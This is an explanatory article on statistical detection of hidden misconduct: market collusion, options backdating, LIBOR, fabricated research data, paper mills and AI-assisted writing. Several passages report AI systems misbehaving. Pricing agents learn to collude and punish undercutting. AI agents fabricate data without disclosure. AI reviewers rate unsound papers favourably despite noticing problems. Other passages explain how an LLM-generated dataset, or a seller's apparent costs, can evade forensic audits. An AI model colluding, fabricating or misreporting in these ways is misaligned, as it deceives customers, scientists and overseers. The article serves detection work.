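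Even so, the Department of Justice found no evidence that the dealers had met and expressly agreed on the rule. No witness could say how it began, and one thought it was at least 30 years old. The department called the parallel quotes some evidence of an illegal agreement but "not conclusive", and also relied on the pressure. Under the settlement order, parallel conduct alone can't prove a violation of its terms. In a separate civil case, 37 firms denied wrongdoing (CBS News) but agreed to pay investors $1.03 billion (The Independent).

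A shared practice can also keep prices high without the usual kind of conspiracy. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, modeled such a market, in which competition doesn't necessarily push spreads down to the dealers' costs, and used the model to explain the missing eighths. The quotes showed that customers were paying more than they needed to, but not whether the dealers had agreed on it, feared one another, or were simply doing what they had been taught.

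### Stock options with convenient dates

A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. A company backdates an option when it pretends to have granted it on an earlier day, when the shares were cheaper. If the shares cost $50 today and cost $40 three weeks ago, backdating an option on 100,000 shares by three weeks gives the executive a hidden gain of $1 million from the start.

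Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, looked for backdating in 5,977 option grants to chief executives. His baseline was the return that a standard model predicts for each share from movements in the wider market. His test statistic was the average abnormal return, the actual return minus this baseline, before and after the grant. For 1,668 grants that didn't follow a yearly schedule, the abnormal return averaged about −3% over the 30 trading days before the grant and nearly +4% over the 30 days after. For scheduled grants, which are harder to backdate, the averages were about −1% and +1%.

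Executives could have produced this pattern without falsifying any dates, by arranging a grant just before good news or delaying the news until after a grant. But Lie noticed that the returns *predicted* from market-wide movements were also low before grants and high afterwards. Executives may well know that their company is about to announce a large order, but they are unlikely to know that the whole stock market will rise next week, and they wouldn't need to know if they chose the grant date afterwards.

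A change in the law made a better test possible. Before August 29, 2002, companies could often wait months to report a grant. After that, executives had to report it within two business days. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, compared unscheduled grants on either side of the change, and then compared the later ones by how quickly they were reported:

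| Grants | Abnormal return, 30 days before | Abnormal return, 30 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms, 2000 to August 2002 | −5.6% | +3.7% |
| Large firms, after the change | −1.0% | +1.0% |
| All firms after the change, reported within one day | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| All firms after the change, reported more than three days later | −3.1% | +7.3% |

The returns for grants reported within a day are indistinguishable from zero. Quick reporting wouldn't have stopped executives from timing grants or news, so those innocent explanations predict no difference between grants reported quickly and those reported late. A pattern that grows with the opportunity to cheat is much stronger evidence of cheating than an unusual average alone.

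Heron and Lie later estimated how common the practice was. In *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated or Manipulated?* (2009), they took 39,888 grants and subtracted each share's return in the 20 trading days before the grant from its return in the 20 days after. Without manipulation, about half of these differences should be negative. If a fraction *p* of grants are manipulated and all of those have positive differences, the share of negative ones, *q*, will be

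*q* = 0.5 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 1 − 2*q*.

About 43.2% of the differences were negative, which gives *p* = 13.6%. For grants reported within a day, the same calculation gives 0.3%. Heron and Lie also checked the 50% baseline on random dates a few months from the real grants, where 52% of the differences were negative. Using 52% would raise the 13.6% estimate to about 17%.

The 13.6% is a population-level estimate, meaning it estimates how much of a collection is affected without judging any single item. It would be a poor guide to particular cases. Positive differences appeared in 56.8% of grants, and under the same assumptions these include the 13.6% that were manipulated, so an accusation against any one grant with a positive difference would be right about 24% of the time. Lie had warned in his first paper that his analysis might be useless for identifying individual firms.

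Documents did identify some firms that backdated stock option grants. The SEC alleged in 2003 that an administrator at Peregrine Systems looked back over the period between quarterly board meetings, picked the day with the lowest share price, and called it the grant date. Investigators found 49 backdated grants at Mercury Interactive. Heron and Lie report that by March 2007, 257 firms had announced internal reviews or come under federal investigation. They estimated that 29.2% of 7,774 firms, or about 2,270, had manipulated at least one grant. If that is roughly right, most of those firms never came under scrutiny.

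### What the LIBOR screens missed

LIBOR was an average of what banks said they would have to pay to borrow from one another. For the main dollar rate in 2008, 16 banks each submitted a figure every morning, and the organisers averaged the middle eight. Banks had two reasons to lie. During the financial crisis, a low figure made a bank look healthy, and at any time a slightly higher or lower rate could benefit traders who had bet on it.

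In May 2008 the Wall Street Journal compared the borrowing rates that banks reported for LIBOR with the price of insurance against each bank's default. A bank that had become riskier to lend to should have reported a higher rate, but several banks reported much lower rates than the insurance prices implied. The two prices measure different things, however, because the insurance usually covers years and LIBOR loans lasted at most a year. The crisis had also disrupted both markets.

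*Libor manipulation?* (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten, Metz and Seow, 2012) used a broader set of screens, comparing LIBOR with other short-term rates and each bank's submissions with the price of insuring against its default. It found questionable patterns in the submissions but concluded that the evidence was inconsistent with effective manipulation of LIBOR's level. A related study by Abrantes-Metz, Villas-Boas and Judge found that the rate's second digits departed from Benford's law for long periods. This is weak evidence of manipulation, because Benford's law is a poor baseline for a rate that hardly moves for months, just as it is for vote counts.

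Barclays settled with British and American regulators in June 2012, and its internal messages confirmed that managers had told staff to submit low figures during the crisis, as the Journal's comparison had suggested. As early as 2005, traders had also been asking the submitters for rates that suited their bets, whether higher or lower.

The second kind was hard to see because it moved LIBOR so little. If one of the middle eight banks raises its submission by a hundredth of a percentage point and stays in the middle eight, LIBOR rises by an eighth of that. On a bet covering $100 billion for three months, that rise is still worth about $312,000. Because the requests went in both directions, much of their effect would also cancel out in a long-run average. It would be better to test whether a bank's submissions moved with its own traders' bets, but outsiders didn't have the records of those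 bets.

### Software that learns to keep prices high

Investigators of NASDAQ and LIBOR could read or listen to what people had said. Investigators of pricing software may have no comparable evidence, because the software can learn to avoid competition without anyone telling it to.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program saw the previous round's prices, chose a new one and learned from its profit. The programs couldn't communicate. As a baseline, the researchers calculated the exact price that competing firms would charge in a single round. On a scale from 0% (the profit at that price) to 100% (a monopoly's profit), the profits of two competing programs were typically 70 to 90%. In the main set-up, profits were 85% with two programs, 64%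 with three and 56% with four.

High profits could just mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other cut its own price in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how economists expect firms to sustain collusion. But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this in a market that hardly changed, and no real firm would lose money for that long.

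Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Nobody published which stations used it, so the researchers inferred this from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Profit margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software, but didn't rise at adopters without a local competitor. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did.

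Software that is better at judging what customers will pay does not easily explain the increase, because it should also have helped the stations without competitors. Stations that buy software may also differ from those that don't, so the researchers used the adoption decisions of each brand's other stations to reduce this problem. The increase began only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which fits programs that slowly learn not to undercut each other. This is good evidence of harm to customers, but even the use of AI is inferred, and there are no tapes to confirm it.

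In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated learning programs that trade on private information about an asset's value. A competitive trader would trade heavily on this information and so push the price toward the true value. The programs learned to hold back, and made higher profits than competitive traders would. When there was little random trading by others, they learned to punish a rival whose aggressive trading moved the price. When there was a lot, they all gave up aggressive strategies too soon after a few unlucky losses, an error Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Both behaviors make markets less informative, but the second involves no threat of punishment.

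Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of pricing agents based on GPT-4, a model now several generations old, compete for 300 rounds. The instructions were to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level, and small differences in the instructions' wording affected how far above. Agents charged more when the instructions stressed profit than when they also included a reminder that lower prices sell more. Some agents' written plans mentioned avoiding a price war. These plans are the closest equivalent to the NASDAQ tapes, though a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe how it set its price.

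### A test based on regret

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, propose a test that needs neither messages nor access to the program's code. It asks whether a seller kept passing up easy profits, as a colluding seller must. In simplified form, an auditor would:

1. Collect the seller's prices and sales, with the probabilities that its software gave to each price it might have chosen.
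2. Take all the rounds in which the seller charged a particular price, say $10.
3. Estimate what another price would have earned in those rounds if the rivals' prices had stayed the same. Software that occasionally tries other prices at random provides the data for this.
4. Subtract the actual profit from the best alternative. The difference is the regret for that price.
5. Repeat for every price the seller used, and add up the results. Where the data leave the answer open, assume the highest regret they allow.
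6. Pass the seller if the average regret per round is close to zero.

Suppose an item costs the seller $6. At $10, the seller sells 50 a round and makes a profit of $200. At $9, they would sell 80 and make $240, so their regret at $10 is $40 a round. A competing seller would soon cut the price, but one who expected a rival to retaliate might keep it at $10, which is the behaviour the test is designed to catch.

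A seller can pass the test by behaving as if its costs were higher, as Hartline and colleagues acknowledge. If the item appeared to cost $8, the profit would be $100 at the higher price and $80 at the lower one, and the seller would pass. An auditor therefore needs an independent estimate of costs. A seller can also fail the test merely because its software sets prices badly, for example because of the learning error that Dou and colleagues found. That may not matter much to a regulator who wants to stop high prices, but it is a false alarm for someone trying to prove a hidden purpose.

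### One supplier, many customers

Competitors can also change prices together because they use the same pricing software. If the software recommends a 5% rent increase whenever a city's flats are nearly full, two landlords who follow it will raise rents on the same day by the same amount, even if they have never heard of each other. Both face the same change in demand, and the software makes their responses identical. Calder-Wang and Kim found in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* that American buildings with pricing software raised rents more than others in good times and cut them more in bad times. Part of this pattern would be expected if landlords had merely become better at following the market.

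The Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, a leading supplier of such software, therefore relied on more than rents. It alleged that competing landlords gave the company confidential data, which it used to recommend prices to all of them. Proving such an arrangement takes contracts, internal documents or the software itself. With a copy of the software, an investigator could repeat Calvano and colleagues' experiment by entering a rival's sudden price cut and seeing whether the program retaliates. Ordinary price records may contain no such cut, particularly if everyone has already learned not to make one.

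## How has invented data been found in science?

A scientific paper usually contains much less data than an election or a market produces. It may report only a few dozen averages, without the individual measurements. Investigators have still exposed false results from averages alone, because people who make up numbers tend to overlook some arithmetic or to underestimate how much real data vary by chance.

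### Averages that cannot exist

Suppose a paper reports that 28 people answered a question in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and that their average answer was 3.48. The answers must add up to a whole number, but a total of 97 gives an average of 3.46 and a total of 98 gives 3.50, so the reported average must be wrong. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced this check. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

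When 28 people give whole-number answers, their average, rounded to two decimal places, can have only 28 of the 100 possible endings from .00 to .99, so an average made up at random would fail the check 72% of the time. The failure rate would fall to 25% with 75 people and to zero with 100 or more. A forger who makes up all 28 answers and then calculates their average will pass.

Brown and Heathers could test figures in 71 of 260 recent psychology articles, and 36 of those 71 had at least one figure that looked impossible. They asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems and received data or details for nine. All nine contained real errors, but these were mostly honest mistakes, such as forgetting to subtract excluded people, selecting the wrong cells in a spreadsheet or copying the wrong numbers into a table. The 12 articles for which they received nothing may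 include worse cases.

Even identifying an error requires knowing how the researchers calculated the score. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) recounts a dispute over experiments on smell and sexual arousal, in which a critic identified several averages as impossible. The researchers replied that each person's score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the averages possible. The 3.48 above would also be possible if each of the 28 people answered two questions, because a total of 195 across 56 answers gives an average that rounds to 3.48.

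### Groups that are too alike or too different

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the new treatment. Before treatment starts, the groups should therefore differ in age, weight and so on only by luck. Forgers often make the groups too similar, perhaps because they think a good trial looks like that. The British anaesthetist John Carlisle developed a test for this:

1. For each characteristic, use the reported averages and spreads to calculate a p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one reported.
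2. Combine the p-values into a single number between 0 and 1 for the whole trial. It falls near one end if the groups are unusually alike and near the other if they are unusually different.
3. Compare many trials. If they are all honest, the combined numbers should spread evenly, with 10% of them within 0.05 of either end.

Carlisle's early work with this method, in 2012, helped expose the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, who had 183 retractions by 2017 (Retraction Watch, 2017). Carlisle later tested 5,087 trials from eight journals in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017). Of the trials that had not been retracted, 15.2% fell in the most extreme tenth of what chance would produce, compared with 43% of the 72 retracted trials.

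He also tried a much stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000. It flagged 82 of the 5,015 unretracted trials, when chance alone would produce about one. But it flagged only eight of the 72 retracted trials, and seven of those were by Fujii and his colleagues. Journals also retract trials for lack of ethical approval, so the other 64 weren't necessarily forgeries, but the test clearly misses many forgeries.

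It also raises false alarms, partly because the calculation treats each characteristic as independent. If one group happens to get more tall people, it will probably be heavier too. Betensky and Chiou (2017), in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, simulated properly randomised trials and found that even moderate correlation could greatly increase the false-positive rate. Rounding can also cause false alarms, since average ages of 53.6 and 54.4 both become 54 and the groups look identical. Barnett (2023), in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, simulated honest trials and found that a similar test of p-values wrongly flagged many with rounded or skewed data. Senn (2017), in *Fishing for fakes with Fisher*, argued that a trial's design can matter too. For example, researchers who deliberately balance their groups by age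 will end up with groups more alike than chance would make them.

The newest large application of Carlisle's test gives some idea of how much these objections matter. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, tested 568 trials from all fields of medicine, then repeated the analysis under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Trials in the extreme tenth |
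|---|---|
| All trials honest, test working perfectly | 10% |
| Real trials, no adjustment | 26.2% |
| Allowing for confusion between two measures of spread | 20.6% |
| Correlation of 0.4 between all characteristics | 17.1% |
| Correlation of 0.8 between all characteristics | 9.2% |

The third row refers to confusing the standard deviation with the standard error. In a group of 100 patients, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error, so printing one in place of the other makes ordinary differences look much larger or smaller than they are. A correlation of 0.8 between all characteristics is implausibly high, so correlation alone probably doesn't explain the excess, but moderate correlation and reporting errors together might explain most of it. The flagged trials also more often had groups that were too different (18.3%) than too alike (7.9%), whereas groups that were too alike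 had exposed Fujii.

The test is more useful on a researcher's whole output than on a single trial, because honest data may look suspicious by chance in one trial but rarely in many. Barnett recommends his improved version for checking trials or authors already under suspicion, and thinks it is hard to screen every submission automatically.

### A pile-up just under 0.05

Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and significant results are easier to publish. This leaves a different trace, an excess of p-values just below 0.05. If there are no real effects, p-values are as common between 0.05 and 0.06 as between 0.04 and 0.05. If there are real effects, the number of p-values falls smoothly as p rises, with no sudden drop at 0.05.

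A hump in published p-values just below 0.05 suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses to get significant results. Someone with p = 0.07 might leave out a few odd participants, or recruit ten more, and stop as soon as the figure drops to 0.048. If journals only rejected insignificant results, the number of published p-values would fall suddenly above 0.05, but there would be no hump below it.

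Such a hump is evidence of selective reporting rather than invention, and it can appear even when every participant is real and every measurement accurate. A forger has no particular reason to stop at 0.048, since data that give 0.003 are just as easy to invent. A hump across a large collection of papers is also weak evidence about any one of them, as the stock-option data were about individual grants.

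Attempts to test single papers have been contentious. According to the blog Replication Index, Gregory Francis calculated that a paper's unbroken run of significant results had only a 1.1% probability without some kind of bias. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show which practice was responsible. Ongchoco, Walter-Terrill and Scholl objected that such tests can raise false alarms when someone runs them after seeing the results.

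### What raw data can add

Raw data help to distinguish invention from error. In *Just post it*, Simonsohn (2012) describes how he investigated the psychologist Dirk Smeesters of Erasmus University Rotterdam, starting from published averages. In one experiment, 169 people in 12 groups took a 20-question quiz. Smeesters had predicted high scores in six groups and low scores in the other six. The averages were between 11.43 and 12.07 in the high-scoring groups and between 9.07 and 9.78 in the low-scoring ones.

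With about 14 people in each group, luck alone should have scattered the averages by roughly 0.75 of a point around their true values, but they scattered by less than a third of that. Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times and got averages this similar only 21 times, even though he made similar averages more likely by assuming that all six groups in each set had the same true average. Because he had run the test only after noticing the similarity, he repeated it on two other papers by Smeesters and found the same problem in both.

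He then obtained data files, which ruled out a simple reporting error and revealed new anomalies. In one study, participants had stated how much they would pay for each of two nearly identical T-shirts. People usually name round prices, but only about a fifth of the prices in the data were multiples of five, as would be expected if someone had picked the numbers at random. Anyone willing to pay a lot for one shirt should also be willing to pay a lot for the other. When Simonsohn ran the study himself, the correlation between the two prices was 0.80, compared with −0.67 in Smeesters's data.

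Smeesters told a university committee that he had selected data to get significant results. He could not produce the raw data behind the findings and resigned in June 2012, according to Retraction Watch's *Following investigation, Erasmus social psychology professor retracts two studies, resigns* (2012). A later inquiry found misconduct in seven papers (Retraction Watch, *Final report in Smeesters case serves up seven retractions*, 2014).

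People still disagreed about what he had done. Erasmus University Rotterdam said he had presumably produced the patterns by leaving out participants who hadn't read the instructions properly. Simonsohn called this nonsense, because leaving out careless answers reduces the noise within each group and should make the averages look *more* different relative to that noise. He seems to be right about the averages, and it is even harder to see how leaving people out would produce the T-shirt prices. The results are unreliable under either explanation.

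*Can I trust this paper?* reports that another editor, Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, asked for the raw data behind 41 manuscripts that looked suspiciously good. The authors withdrew 21 of them, and he rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or didn't match the results. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that a check of 153 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, all with data on individual patients, found false data in 44%. Neither figure is a good estimate for science as a whole, because Miyakawa chose suspicious papers and the trials were all submitted to one journal.

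### Duplicated images and paper mills

Nobody seems to have counted how many cases began with statistics and how many with a tip-off or a duplicated image. Barnett writes that investigators have found fraudulent researchers in ad hoc ways, including through whistleblowers and readers who noticed something strange. Bramley remarks in *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (2024) that nobody had explored how journals detect trials with false results. Fujii's case is probably the greatest success of the statistical approach, but his 183 retractions are less than 0.4% of the 47,387 that Retraction Watch had recorded by March 2024.

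That total comes from *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a study of paper mills, which are businesses that mass-produce poor or fabricated papers and sell them to researchers who want publications. A paper from a mill may look unremarkable alone, so Richardson and colleagues looked for connections between papers. They found 2,213 articles that shared images supposedly taken from different experiments. Articles that shared an image tended to appear in the same year and with the same publisher, as one would expect if a mill had sold them in batches. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213 articles.

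Richardson and colleagues also examined the 18,329 editors of the journal PLOS ONE. For each editor, they compared the number of accepted papers that the journal later retracted with the number expected by chance. They did the same for papers that readers had criticised on the website PubPeer, and looked for authors whose papers went unusually often to the editors flagged by these tests. They identified 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of its retracted ones. More than half of the 45 had also had their own papers retracted.

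Those numbers are hard to explain by bad luck. But the method works only after other people have found the bad papers. Also, once a journal suspects an editor, it may check everything that editor accepted, which would make the concentration look stronger than it was.

The broker ARDA guarantees its customers publication in a changing list of journals. One of them, a journal on HIV care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts. The database Scopus covered some of the journals on ARDA's 2020 list and later dropped a third of those, compared with 0.5% of journals generally. ARDA adapted by replacing a group of the dropped journals on its website with new ones in May 2021.

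Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected paper-mill articles has doubled every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature as a whole doubles every 15 years. They acknowledge that some of the growth in suspected articles may come from people looking harder, and that fraud may always have been common.

A paper mill can also produce papers without inventing any data. It could take a public health survey, compare one habit after another with one disease after another, and write up the statistically significant results. Even if none of 1,000 such comparisons reflected a real link, about 50 would have p-values below 0.05. GRIM and Carlisle's test would find nothing wrong because the data are real, so the evidence would be the number of nearly identical papers.

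### Datasets invented by AI

When Carlisle's large study came out in 2017, an accompanying editorial warned that it would be "quite easy" for dishonest authors to learn to produce data that passed his test. The journal's editor, Andrew Klein, who also had human forgers in mind, replied that imitating natural randomness is extremely difficult, and that people still submit plagiarised papers even though plagiarism-detection software is freely available.

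Early attempts with AI seemed to support Klein. In 2023, Nature asked two specialists, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to examine a fake eye-surgery trial that GPT-4 had generated. Many patients' names didn't match their sex, and their ages clustered suspiciously. Patients' eyesight before surgery didn't correlate with their eyesight afterwards. The eye-imaging measurements did pass a check for non-random patterns in the digits. M. Wjst argued in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* that producing a credible dataset was much more complicated than Nature's report suggested.

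Wjst later took part in an experiment that tested this. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for fictional eye studies and ran 304 tests on them. They found signs of fabrication in 103 of the tests. The most common signs, with 12 instances each, were names that didn't match the patient's sex, first visits at weekends, and almost no correlation between measurements. Repeated last digits, a classic sign of human forgery, turned up only seven times.

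They then used these results to write detailed instructions for a customised version of the chatbot, which produced 12 new datasets. This time only 14 of the 304 tests found anything, and four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic.

Detecting eight out of 12 may not stop a forger who can run the same tests, because the forger needs only one dataset that passes. If each attempt has an independent one-in-three chance of passing, at least one of ten attempts will pass 98% of the time. The forger can then discard the others without anyone else seeing them.

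Language models still have difficulty guessing how measurements are related. Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, found that GPT-4o could closely approximate a real surgical dataset when they supplied its summary statistics. But in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, a November 2026 study of hip-fracture patients, three newer models reproduced the averages they were given with varying success, and got the correlations they were not given substantially wrong. An investigator could exploit this weakness only for a while, or against a careless forger. Someone with a real dataset could give the model the correct correlations, or keep the real patients and change only their outcomes.

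AI also changes what an investigator can infer from GRIM. A model that writes a table of averages directly may well include impossible ones, but one that first generates the individual patient data and calculates the averages from it won't. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which tries to detect invented tables from how probable their contents are, points out that the older checks were not designed for papers written entirely by a model.

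Invented data may not involve a dishonest researcher. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents fabricated data without disclosing it. They did so less often when the instructions didn't press them to finish the task. The paper also describes an experiment in which AI reviewers sometimes noticed integrity problems in convincing but unsound papers and still gave those papers favourable scores.

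## What marks has AI already left on public writing?

AI has changed the vocabulary of scientific papers so much that simple word counts show it, even though nobody can reliably tell whether AI helped write a particular paper. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" suddenly became much more common. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, found that "underscore" and related words had increased up to 29-fold. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Little of this is covert influence. Many authors presumably used a chatbot to polish or translate their text, which Thelwall and Kousha welcome because it helps people whose first language isn't English. But the change in vocabulary is a good test of whether anyone can measure small AI effects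 spread over millions of texts.

### Single texts and whole collections

Detectors that judge one text at a time have a poor record. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reports a March 2023 test of seven popular detectors on 91 essays that people had written for a test of English as a foreign language. The detectors classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but made almost no such mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. They were also easy to fool. When ChatGPT rewrote its own college application essays in "literary language", the detection rate fell from as much as 100% to at most 13%.

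One might hope that such errors would average out over a large collection. To check, Liang mixed human and AI-written sentences from conference peer reviews in known proportions, and had four detectors classify each sentence:

| True AI share | RADAR | Deepfake Text Detect | Fast-DetectGPT | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.3% | 0.2% | 11.3% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 99.4% | 0.2% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
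| 25% | 99.4% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 18.8% |

Only the BERT classifier's estimates changed much with the true share, and they were still six points too low when the true share was 25%. Liang's method, which estimates the share without classifying any sentence, stayed within 2.4 points of the true share in the same kind of test.

### What one common word can show

The simplest way to estimate such a share needs no sample of AI writing. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, applied it to 1.19 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. They calculated the monthly share of papers containing each of several hundred words, fitted a straight line to each word's figures for 2018 to 2022, and extended the line to the end of 2025. Based on this baseline, 33% of abstracts in December 2025 should have contained the word "these",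 but 50% did.

Call the observed share *q* and the expected share *p*. Let β be the share of abstracts that authors wrote with AI help, and *a* the share of those AI-assisted abstracts that contain the word. The observed share is then a mixture of human and AI-assisted writing:

*q* = (1 − β) × *p* + β × *a*, so β = (*q* − *p*) / (*a* − *p*).

Nobody knows *a*, because nobody knows which abstracts had AI help. But it can't be more than 1, and a larger *a* means a smaller β. Setting *a* to 1 therefore gives the lowest share that could explain the data:

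β ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25.

Out of 1,000 abstracts, 500 contain "these" when only 330 would be expected to. Even if AI put the word into every abstract it helped write, it must have helped write at least 250 or so to account for the extra 170, since about 80 of those would have contained the word anyway. If AI used "these" in only 80% of the abstracts it helped write, it would have helped write 36% of all abstracts.

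The same figures show why AI help is much harder to detect in a single text. If 250 of the 500 abstracts with "these" had AI help, the word alone gives only even odds that any one of them did. But the sample has roughly 10,000 papers a month, so the sampling error in the observed 50% is only about half a percentage point.

### How 25% became 89%

An AI-assisted abstract that lacks the word "these" may well contain "potential" or "delves", so Holzwarth and colleagues counted the texts that contained at least one word from a set. As the set grows, *a* gets closer to 1 and the lower bound gets closer to the true share. If the set grows too large, though, nearly every human text also contains one of its words. Then *q* − *p* and 1 − *p* are both tiny, and a small error in either can change the result greatly.

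*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) had identified 379 words, such as "these" and "delves", that could appear in a paper on any subject and whose use had risen unusually. To choose how many of these words to use, they tried sets that included increasingly common words, discarded results with a standard error above 2.5 points, and kept the highest bound. For abstracts in December 2025, the 200 rarest words give a bound of 11%, while the best set gives 68%. For full papers, the figure is 89%.

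Signs of AI help appear somewhere in 89% of papers. For random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections, 32% in methods sections and 40% across the whole paper.

Holzwarth and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated collections of 100,000 texts with known shares of AI use, and its error was always below two percentage points. But the simulation assumed that human vocabulary never changed and that each word appeared independently of the others. The test therefore confirms that the arithmetic works if the baseline is right, but the baseline is the part in doubt. A survey by the publisher Wiley provides some outside support. More than 70% of its respondents in mid-2025 said they used AI for help with writing, and the estimate for papers from the whole of 2025 was 77%.

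Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, checked the baseline by applying a similar method to years before ChatGPT, when the AI share should be zero. In those years, the gap between observed and expected use of a set of words never exceeded 2.9 points. For January to August 2026 it was 33.0 points, so there is little doubt that Korean abstracts have changed. The size of the AI share is less certain. The gap alone gives a lower bound of 33.0%, while the method of Holzwarth and colleagues, which divides the gap by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the expected frequency, gives 72.1%. Both are valid lower bounds if the baseline is right, but dividing by a small 1 − *p* magnifies any error in the baseline. Lee also cites Topaz and Bahl's objection that a shift in vocabulary isn't a calibrated measure of how many authors use AI.

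### Two answers from the same abstracts

Liang's method requires a sample of AI writing, which is made by having a language model produce versions of texts from before ChatGPT. The method then compares how often each word occurs in the human and AI texts. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of the sentences under study. Then a quarter of the sentences under study are probably AI-written, because a mix of three-quarters human and one-quarter AI sentences would have the word in 2% of them. The method uses many words together and estimates the AI-written share as the one that makes the observed text most probable.

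For computer-science abstracts in early 2024, this approach gave about 18%. Geng and Trotta (2024) used a related method on the same source in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* and got about 35%. The difference probably comes mostly from the samples of AI writing. Geng and Trotta asked GPT-3.5 to "revise the following sentences" in real abstracts. Liang's samples came from a model that expanded outlines into full prose, which changes the wording more.

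Suppose a word has become 35% more frequent. If AI revision doubles the word's frequency, as it did for "significant" in Geng and Trotta's test on computer-science abstracts, the rise implies that AI revised 35% of the texts. If the test had used a model that triples the frequency, the same rise would imply only 17.5%. Liang's checks fit this explanation. Abstracts that a model had only proofread raised the estimate by about one percentage point, while restructured abstracts raised it to about 50% and fully generated ones to as much as 97%. A lightly polished abstract would therefore add little to Liang's estimate, but might count in full in Geng and Trotta's.

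So neither number is simply the share of authors who used AI. Geng and Trotta call theirs a relative value and note that it could exceed 100% if authors used more specific prompts than those in the study.

Liang also applied the mixture method outside science. He estimated that by the summer of 2024, AI accounted for 17.7% of the text in complaints to an American consumer agency, 13.7% in United Nations press releases, and about 24% in corporate releases on one platform. The estimate for complaints before ChatGPT was 1.5%, a fair indication of how much human text the method wrongly attributes to AI. These estimates are more than two years old, and the shares are probably higher now.

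### Why this was an easy case

Researchers knew when ChatGPT was released, and they could compare later papers with millions of earlier ones that people had certainly written without it. Heavy use also made the change easier to detect. If AI had helped with only 1% of abstracts, the share containing "these" would have risen by at most 0.67 percentage points, hardly more than the monthly sampling error. And for about 18 months most people used the same model, GPT-3.5, so its peculiarities added up in the same direction.

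At first, hardly anyone tried to hide AI wording, because few people knew that "delve" was a sign of it. Once they knew, the word declined, while markers that had attracted less attention kept rising. Newer models may also explain part of the decline, since GPT-5 favors "delve" much less than its predecessors did. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a computing conference, describes lists of marker words as having a "short shelf life". Researchers can look for new marks, such as the rise of antithesis examined in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), but people can learn to avoid those too.

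Ordinary editing may already hide much AI use. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 85% of papers from South Korea showed AI help in 2025, compared with 28% from the UK. People writing in a second language have more reason to use AI. But *Delving into LLM-assisted writing* had suggested that native speakers might use it just as often and be better at noticing and removing its unnatural words. The word counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

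### From writing into speech

Words that AI favours may appear in papers only because authors pasted in AI text, so unscripted speech is better evidence that people have adopted the words themselves. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation. Its baseline for each word was a weighted mix of other words whose frequency had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

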